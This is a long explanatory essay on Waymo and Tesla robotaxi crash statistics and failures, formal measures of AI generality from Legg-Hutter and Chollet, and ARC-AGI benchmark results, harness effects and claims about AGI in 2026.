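The comparison takes care because self-driving companies must report even slight injuries, while human drivers often don't report crashes at all. Waymo's analysts take the human crashes from police records and raise the count of injury crashes to account for the 32% that the regulator estimates are never reported to the police. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of a city where Waymo's cars drive most, since busy districts are more dangerous.

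The serious-injury figure amounts to about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Chance can noticeably affect a count that small, but even the top of its exact 95% interval (about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes) is about 85% below the human benchmark. Bias in the comparison is a bigger concern than chance. The benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so Waymo's cars have a smaller lead over an alert, sober person than the table suggests. The figures also don't adjust for the time of day or include much snow. Deaths alone are too rare for a firm conclusion, since Americans drive nearly 100 million miles for each road death.

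Waymo's cars avoid some types of crash better than others. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against an expected 169. Those 88 make up almost half of all their injury crashes. These counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault, and even careful driving can do little to prevent being hit from behind.

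Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published an earlier version of this analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* reports 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* lists that result along with large reductions for pedestrians and cyclists.

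The IIHS researchers independently analyzed crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure, so the two analyses agree better than their headlines suggest. The IIHS team still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which companies do not have to publish.

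Tesla has supplied much less evidence. In July 2026 it told investors that its cars had driven 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). At the injury-crash rate for human drivers in Austin in Waymo's data, people would average about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance and would have none about 29% of the time. Tesla's claim is therefore consistent with ordinary human driving, even if "notable" covers every injury.

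In September, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel. A day later, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the regulator's interest. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) relays Electrek's count of eight crashes in the first two months. We can't compare that count with human drivers' record without knowing the mileage and how severe the crashes were.

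At the end of October 2025, the Chinese company Baidu reported that its Apollo Go service was providing more than 250,000 driverless rides a week and had covered a total of 140 million driverless kilometres. Its scale was similar to Waymo's at the time, but it is hard to judge safety from distances and ride counts without crash reports.

### Two failures and their repair

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software is designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the software sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car stood still until someone replied. At about 5 pm, requests began arriving faster than the staff could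 answer them.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 vehicles in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and more than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. But the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

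Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The staffing did fail, but a human driver who had crossed two or three dark junctions would have realised that the power was out across the neighbourhood and stopped asking for confirmation at each one. Waymo's staff had to supply that fact. They set up a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests, and an alert for any sudden rise in requests about dark signals. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, described a related weakness in its analysis. Some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to untangle if the system treats each car separately.

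The other failure involved school buses. US drivers must stop and wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed and then drove past. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Its software had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. An August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

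Each part made sense on its own. A driver should wait for a school bus and should avoid obstructing one, and anyone who understands why the bus has stopped can tell which rule applies. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October after noticing that such events had become more common. They changed the priorities and updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November, then filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Police had issued 12 citations, but there had been no collisions.

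The fix did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) notes that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

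In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the repair had been adequate (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the repair. Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

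When engineers cannot repair a self-driving car's software quickly, they make the car safer by narrowing its domain. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in anyway. The same day, the company changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. Waymo told the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that this was an interim remedy while it worked on a final one. Waymo also restricted freeway driving after it emerged that cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed, according to a recall notice from NHTSA.

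### How much remote assistance matters

Remote assistance does not by itself disqualify a car from Level 4, because a person who only advises the car is not driving it. The line between advising and driving can be unclear, though. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blogger who writes as Motorhead (2026) reads federal crash reports as showing five interventions by Tesla's remote operators, and argues that they cast doubt on the company's claim to Level 4. The objection is strong if the remote operators were steering.

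Waymo's safety record over 271 million miles belongs to a system of cars and remote staff, so it doesn't measure the cars' abilities alone. The cars deserve nearly all the credit if the staff mostly confirm what the software would have done anyway, but people are supplying some of the generality if they mostly resolve scenes that the software can't interpret. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth. Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car, and it concedes in its own filing that, without expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain whether the help was necessary.

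### General models inside the car

Driving software used to consist mostly of separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, with many handwritten rules. Developers are now replacing more of it with large neural networks, some of which began as general models. In 2024 Waymo researchers presented EMMA, an experimental system based on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. It took in camera images, a route instruction and the car's recent positions, and wrote out the car's future positions as text. Training it on several driving tasks together improved its results on each. But it could process only a few frames at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed too much computation to be practical in a car.

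In December 2025, Waymo described a more practical arrangement. A fast network combines the sensor data for routine driving, and a vision-language model, which is an LLM that can also process images, helps when the car needs to understand what is happening in a scene. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle, the lane beside it may be clear, but a sensible driver would still turn back. General knowledge about fire helps here even if the training data contain few burning cars. Waymo then trains smaller networks, which can run on the car's computers, to imitate the large ones.

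General models also help before a car reaches the road. In February 2026 Waymo presented a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. The simulator produces matching camera and lidar data for scenes the fleet has rarely or never encountered, and the demonstrations included a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street. Two months later a Waymo car drove into floodwater. Simulation helps a car handle an event only if developers choose to include that event, the simulation is realistic and the training changes what the car does.

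These methods let a car handle more situations, but driving is still the only task it can do. Gemini can write a recipe, but a network trained to turn sensor data into a path for a car cannot, even if it learned partly from Gemini during development.

### One task, many situations

Someone who thinks the label "narrow" is unfair can point to those 7,000 dark signals. Each junction had its own mix of confused drivers and pedestrians, and the cars got through nearly all of them without instructions written for each one. A Waymo car can also usually handle street layouts and bad driving that it has never met before. This is real generalisation, and it took far longer to achieve than superhuman chess.

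A self-driving car generalises only within driving, even if one divides driving into hundreds of smaller tasks, such as merging, parking and yielding to ambulances, and the car does many of them. These tasks all end in the same few outputs (steering, braking and accelerating), and people decided in advance which of them the car should learn. People also decide when it may enter a new city, and they withdraw it from roads it can't manage.

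Removing those limits would produce a Level 5 car, which would still be a narrow system by the definition used for Deep Blue because it could only drive. A human taxi driver can also carry a suitcase to the door, notice that a passenger is having a stroke, and learn a different job.

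## How can the generality of a system be measured?

A taxi driver is more general than a robotaxi, but it is hard to say by how much. Counting tasks doesn't help, because driving can count as one task or several hundred, depending on how one divides it. Roitblat points out that even a pocket calculator can solve a nearly infinite number of problems. A measure of generality therefore needs a rule for which tasks to include and how much each one counts.

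### Every environment a computer could simulate

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI", and Marcus Hutter proposed including everything. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned that phrase into a formula. An environment in their sense is any game, puzzle or job that a computer could simulate. It gives the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in each environment at 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

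Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment. K is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. With this weighting, agents that expect simple patterns do better on average.

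Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist scores 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the others, while a generalist scores 0.5 in all three.

- Specialist: (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) + (1/8 × 0) = 0.5
- Generalist: (1/2 × 0.5) + (1/4 × 0.5) + (1/8 × 0.5) = 0.4375

The specialist gets the higher Υ, even though it is useless in two of the three environments. The generalist would need to score more than about 0.57 in every environment to overtake it. Υ combines generality and performance in a single total, so a high enough score on one heavily weighted task can make up for a narrow range, and readers can't tell from the total whether it reflects generality or high performance on a few tasks.

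A specialist in a complex environment scores much lower. One that could play only the third game would score 0.125. Deep Blue also scores low, because it can only play chess and a program that describes chess is fairly long. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, since that learner gains a little in almost every environment.

The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but that can be enough to change how agents rank. If the first environment took three bits to describe and the third took one, the specialist above would drop to 0.125 and the generalist would stay at 0.4375. Legg and Hutter expect the choice to matter little for very capable agents, but admit they have no elegant solution.

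A more practical problem is that no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that this makes it hard to build a working test. The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for weighting those environments.

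The main drawback of Υ as a measure of AGI is that people might score low on it. Much of the human brain processes sensory information, and Legg and Hutter say it is hard to know how people would do in complex artificial environments. A system could score higher than people on Υ and still be unable to do most human jobs.

### No free lunch

Some critics told Legg and Hutter that universal intelligence was impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorem. According to this theorem, any two methods of learning or searching do equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem counts equally.

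For example, suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. There are eight such strings, and each opening pair begins two of them, one ending in 0 and one in 1. A program that guesses 1 after 11 is therefore right about 111 and wrong about 110. The same holds for the other pairs, so any rule for guessing gets exactly four of the eight strings right.

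The theorem implies that a learner has to make assumptions, because past data alone can't favour one continuation over another. It doesn't imply that every method does equally well in the real world, or that AGI is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to Υ, which gives some environments more weight than others. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds that nearly all long strings have almost no pattern, so an unweighted average over all problems mostly covers problems with nothing to learn. The problems people care about share a lot of structure, and the assumptions built into neural networks suit it well.

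In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) applies the theorem to people as well. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, a task that resembles navigation. When they have to find the longest route instead, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is specialised, and that "general" only makes sense relative to a chosen range of tasks. He recommends using the range that people can handle, a choice Legg and Hutter had deliberately avoided.

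### People as the yardstick

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 grading scheme from Google DeepMind that Legg co-wrote, compares systems with people. It grades narrow and general systems in separate columns but by the same standards.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri |
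| Expert | Better than about 90% of skilled adults | Spelling and grammar checkers |
| Virtuoso | Better than about 99% of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish |

The grid avoids the problem in the toy case above, because no amount of skill at one game can move a system from the narrow column to the general one. But the general column still has no agreed list of tasks. Roitblat's more basic objection is that a scale assumes gradual progress toward general intelligence, which he thinks may instead depend on inventions that produce no partial results until they work.

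In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed scoring AI systems on ten domains of ability, each worth 10% of the total. They took the domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the leading psychological account of how human abilities are related. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A well-educated adult would score 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

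GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its score is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. A total score can also hide a serious gap, since a model with full marks in nine domains and zero for storing memories would score 90%.

Chollet had objected to broad collections of tests several years earlier. If developers know the tasks in advance, they can prepare a system for each one, so adding tasks measures more skills but not the ability to learn. High skill is a sign of wider ability in a person but not in a machine, as with chess.

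### How developers can buy skill

Chollet writes that developers can give a system skill in two ways. One is to build in priors, meaning knowledge the system has before it learns anything. Deep Blue got most of its chess knowledge this way. The other is to supply a huge amount of training data. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play. But within days of the public getting access to it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

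A program could store a huge table of situations and good responses, and answer each new situation with the response to the nearest stored one. With enough entries, this program could play any video game well. But it would fail in any situation far from those in the table, and adding entries for one game would not improve its ability to learn another.

Chollet therefore distinguishes system-centric generalisation, which is handling situations that the system itself hasn't met, from developer-aware generalisation, which is handling situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. A Waymo car shows system-centric generalisation when it crosses an unfamiliar junction where the traffic lights are out. But Waymo's engineers had planned for such outages, so the crossing is weak evidence of developer-aware generalisation. People are capable of developer-aware generalisation even if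 evolution is treated as their developer, because they can handle situations that none of their ancestors experienced.

Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation:

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that involve no uncertainty | A noughts-and-crosses program that goes through every possible position |
| Local | New cases of a familiar kind, after many examples | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
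| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide group of related tasks | A Level 5 car, or a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | People |

In 2019, Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation. He uses "generality" to mean extreme generalisation across the range of human tasks.

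### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how much the tasks require it to generalise. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. In symbols, slightly simplified:

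I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here ω is how much the people making the comparison value a task, and θ is the skill level that counts as solving it. C is one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only courses that bring the system to θ, so a learner that often fails gets a lower score. P stands for priors, E for experience and GD for generalisation difficulty.

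Chollet measures these last three with shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter did for environments. Let H(S) be the length of the shortest program S that solves the task. Let H(S | X) be the length of what one would still have to write if one already had X. Then

P = (H(S) − H(S | start)) / H(S)

GD = H(S | start, fit) / H(S)

where "start" is the system before training and "fit" is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. P is therefore the share of the solution that the system has at the outset. GD is the share that it can get neither from its starting knowledge nor from simply matching the examples. E adds up the new, relevant information about the solution that the system receives at each step of training, again as a share of H(S).

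Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with GD = 0.4, and both start with P = 0.2. If the first needs E = 0.2 and the second needs E = 0.6, the first has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.4 = 1 and the second has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The first system counts as twice as intelligent on this task, although a test of final skill would show no difference. Deep Blue would score almost zero for chess, because it had nearly the whole solution at the start and GD was close to zero.

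Nobody can calculate this formula exactly either, because H, like K, is uncomputable. Chollet acknowledges that the choice of tasks and of ω is also subjective. In practice, he recommends comparing systems with similar priors, giving them the same small number of examples and using tasks their developers haven't seen. He built a test along these lines.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle gives about three examples of an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. In one puzzle, the rule is to move a red shape until it touches a blue one. In another, it is to complete a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and has to produce the output grid, with the right size and every square correct. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 squares and use ten colours.

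The puzzles contain no words or other learned symbols. They rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or very early childhood, such as understanding that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, and being able to count and compare small numbers. This keeps P roughly equal for people and machines, at least in principle. The small number of examples limits E, and keeping a set of puzzles private prevents developers from preparing for those puzzles.

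*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the annual competition, says that two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, a harder sequel, the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two ordinary members of the public had solved, out of the two to ten who attempted each one. The common claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 therefore means that every puzzle is solvable without training, not that a typical person would get them all right.

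Machines scored poorly on the puzzles for about five years and then improved quickly. The best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition, according to ARC Prize (2024), the foundation that runs the tests. That December, an early version of OpenAI's o3 passed 75%. In November 2026, several models reached 98.5% (ARC Prize, *Results*). On ARC-AGI-2, the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% at about 20 cents a puzzle. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 95.8%. Four teams in the 2026 competition passed 85%, and the best scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

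These scores reflect preparation for the test as well as general progress. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that AI companies now tune their systems to ARC's particular logic. Competition entrants do so openly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Several copies of an open-source language model write programs that transform the grids and test those programs on the examples, and a later step inspects and revises their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, none decisive on its own. The system works out each rule from a few examples, but people worked hard to make it good at this kind of puzzle.

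### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests whether a system can choose what to try next, which a puzzle that displays all its examples at once can't do. It consists of 135 small, handmade video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but gets no rules and no stated goal. The player has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge in later levels that add new features. At least two people have solved each game without special training.

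The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes. To set a baseline for each level, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who finished the level. A system scores 100% if it completes every level of every game without using more actions than the baseline, so a low score can mean that it failed levels or that it used far more actions than that.

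Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best model scored 0.51% at the benchmark's launch and 7.78% in July. Scores then rose rapidly, though they depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
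| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.72% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports the November scores on the standard harness. ARC Prize's results page lists the higher scores without naming a harness, but Claude Fable 5.2's 97.72% presumably comes from its provider's harness, since the model scored 79% on the standard one.

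### What the harness changes

Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Every company's model plays under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed this way. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features each company designed for its own model. For GPT-6 Astra, the adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. The adapter doesn't give the model the rules of the games.

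Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points higher than on the standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. On games the model solved under both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were more than three times as fast.

The jump from 7.78% to 99.9% that many news reports described therefore combines a change of model with a change of harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage made this mistake. On the standard harness, which gives a fairer comparison of the two models, the score rose from 7.78% to 62.7%. OpenAI had already found that keeping earlier reasoning and condensing conversations tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score (OpenAI, 2026, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores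 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*).

Which harness is better depends on what one wants to measure. The Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions under which people played, because a person doesn't lose their train of thought after every move. The standard harness also tests how well a model can decide what to write down. Neither harness gives the model a method for solving the games.

Schema, a harness built by Zeng and colleagues, has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema and 13.33% without it. Part of the gain came from a rule that replayed low-scoring games and kept the better result. More importantly, Schema's developers supplied the strategy and could study the public games in advance, so the score isn't a clean measure of developer-aware generalisation.

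### Faster than people, but at games

GPT-6 Astra, playing with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. If anything, the comparison favors people, because the baseline excludes anyone who gave up on a level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out how a game operates, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected models to remain less efficient than people even after they learned to finish the games.

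In Chollet's terms, the number of actions measures experience, the E in his formula, but not priors. Before its first move, GPT-6 Astra had processed far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and nobody knows how much that helped. ARC Prize tried to make such knowledge useless by inventing unfamiliar games. For earlier models, the knowledge could even do harm. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's study of 160 recorded runs, found that the models kept mistaking the games for Tetris, Frogger, Breakout and others, and wasted actions on rules that didn't apply.

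The comparison also leaves out computing costs. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, and estimates that a tester's brain used less than a tenth of a cent's worth of energy per game. People are still far more efficient than AI systems if efficiency is measured by energy rather than experience.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a full score wouldn't prove that a system had reached this standard, and it repeated the point after GPT-6 Astra's success. The benchmark's games are small, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Each game has a fixed goal, which the player must discover. A job such as running a school has none of these features. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026),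 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, calls the result impressive but suspects that the model will have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, because each one reveals something that people can do and machines can't. By its definition, a model that fails such a task is not yet AGI, but passing removes only one piece of evidence against the model, and there may be others that nobody has turned into a test. That evidence is getting harder to find, though. It took about five years for a model to pass 75% on ARC-AGI-1, while in about five months scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% on the more favourable harness.

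### From a score to a method

Roitblat objects that all such tests commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent. General intelligence would produce a high score, but something else might too, so the score can't establish the cause. In his example, you can't tell who took the cookies just because they are missing. He suggests that a model could pass ARC-AGI-1 without general intelligence if developers generated every grid pattern that fits the test's constraints and paid people to label each one with its rule. The model would then only reproduce the labellers' decisions.

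The plan wouldn't work if taken literally, because even a 10 by 10 grid with ten colours has 10¹⁰⁰ possible patterns. Most of them are meaningless, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to label. Developers can feasibly do a more modest version, in which they train a model on many puzzles that use the same kinds of rules as the real test, so that few of the test's rules are new to it.

Legg and Hutter would reply that the method doesn't matter. They discuss a machine that succeeds by looking up every answer in an impossibly large table, and say they don't care how it works as long as it succeeds in a very wide range of environments. That answer suits Υ, which covers every environment, but a real test covers only a sample. To predict how a system will do in the other environments, we need some idea of how it passed the test.

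Roitblat is right that a score can't prove which method a system used, but it can still make one explanation more likely than another:

odds after the score = odds before × P(score if the system learns new rules) / P(score if it uses another method)

Suppose a system that can learn new rules has a 50% chance of reaching some score on hidden puzzles, and a system that has only memorised published answers has a 1% chance. Reaching that score multiplies the odds of learning over memorisation by 50. But a system with extensive practice on similar puzzles might also have a 50% chance, in which case the score leaves the odds of learning over practice unchanged.

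Hidden tasks rule out memorised answers much better than they rule out specialised practice. ARC Prize keeps some of the ARC-AGI-3 games hidden so that nobody can memorise them. Its competition is stricter, because entries run without internet access on puzzles their developers never see. The 91.25% score on ARC-AGI-2 is strong evidence that a machine can work out rules nobody gave it, but weak evidence of generality, since people built the winning entries for this one test. GPT-6 Astra wasn't built only for ARC-AGI-3, so its score is better evidence of a broad ability, though outsiders don't know how many similar games were in its training data.

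Recordings of play give some direct evidence about a system's method. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. That level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter, but the second required matching shapes and pushing them, and the model never recovered. This supports Roitblat, because the first level alone would have suggested that the model understood the game. It also shows that a tester can check for understanding by changing the task until the right and wrong theories lead to different results.

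GPT-6 Astra's recordings look very different. It kept notes on positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it had made up. When ARC Prize let it write code in a separate trial, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze and added rules for combat and moving guards. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened, which a table of stored answers wouldn't need to do.

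Such records are incomplete, however. A model's written reasoning may not match the calculations that produced its moves. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the standard tests, so ARC Prize had to study it in a different mode from the one used for its official score. The Provider Adapter preserves GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between moves, but ARC Prize cannot see that reasoning. The run that scored 99.9% is therefore harder to inspect than the one that scored 62.7%.

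## Are the best models of 2026 general?

The language models that nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 can also draft contracts, repair software and plan a business, and nobody built them specifically for any of those jobs. Some researchers conclude from this breadth that AGI is already here. Others point to ordinary work the models still get wrong, or to abilities they lack.

### Why predicting words might be enough

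Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said in 2023 that AGI was already here because LLMs could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas attributes those abilities to the skills needed to predict text well. A model can finish "once upon a" by knowing a familiar phrase, but it needs to add times to finish "the train leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes, so it arrives at", and it needs some medicine to finish "the most likely cause of this rash is". People have written about nearly everything they think about, so training a model to predict text well teaches it a little of nearly every skill. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity.

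Language doesn't play this role in people. As Musser points out, people who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas thinks LLMs are different because their linguistic and reasoning abilities don't separate cleanly. LLMs can also use other programs to compensate for their weaknesses.

This explains why an LLM will attempt almost any task a user can describe, but not how well it will do. A model can also improve its predictions by memorising common sums instead of learning to add. Showing that the models are general in a stronger sense requires evidence of what they can do.

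### The argument in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 *Nature* comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, concludes that current LLMs are generally intelligent. The four writers work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they then require both breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains).

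They also say a system can be generally intelligent without being perfect, mastering every subject, working like a human brain or outdoing people. They reason that no individual person is perfect or has mastered everything, yet we call people generally intelligent.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whatever hypothesis best accounts for the evidence. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head to check for understanding. We see the colleague hold conversations and solve problems, and intelligence explains this better than luck does. Chen and colleagues want to judge machines in the same way, and they sort the evidence into three tiers:

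| Tier | What a system must do |
|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Show basic literacy and hold an adequate conversation |
| Expert level | Win olympiad gold medals, solve PhD-level problems in several fields, and reason competently about creative and practical matters |
| Superhuman level | Make revolutionary scientific discoveries |

In their view, leading LLMs had reached the first two tiers by early 2026. They don't require models to reach the third, because hardly any people do.

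Part of the evidence for the lowest tier comes from a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, also at UC San Diego. Each judge texted with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, but the researchers had told it to play a shy young person who used internet slang. When it had no such persona, judges picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, slightly more often than the far more capable GPT-4o. The judges were evidently responding to style as much as to ability, so the test is better evidence that a model can pass for a person in a short chat than that it can do what a person can.

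The expert tier matters more to the argument, but much expert work lacks the clear answers of olympiad problems and PhD-level questions, and the models have more trouble with it.

### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Information Age, 2026). He considered the model's ability to operate a user's computer especially important. In another interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia is one of OpenAI's main partners, then wrote that "AGI has arrived".

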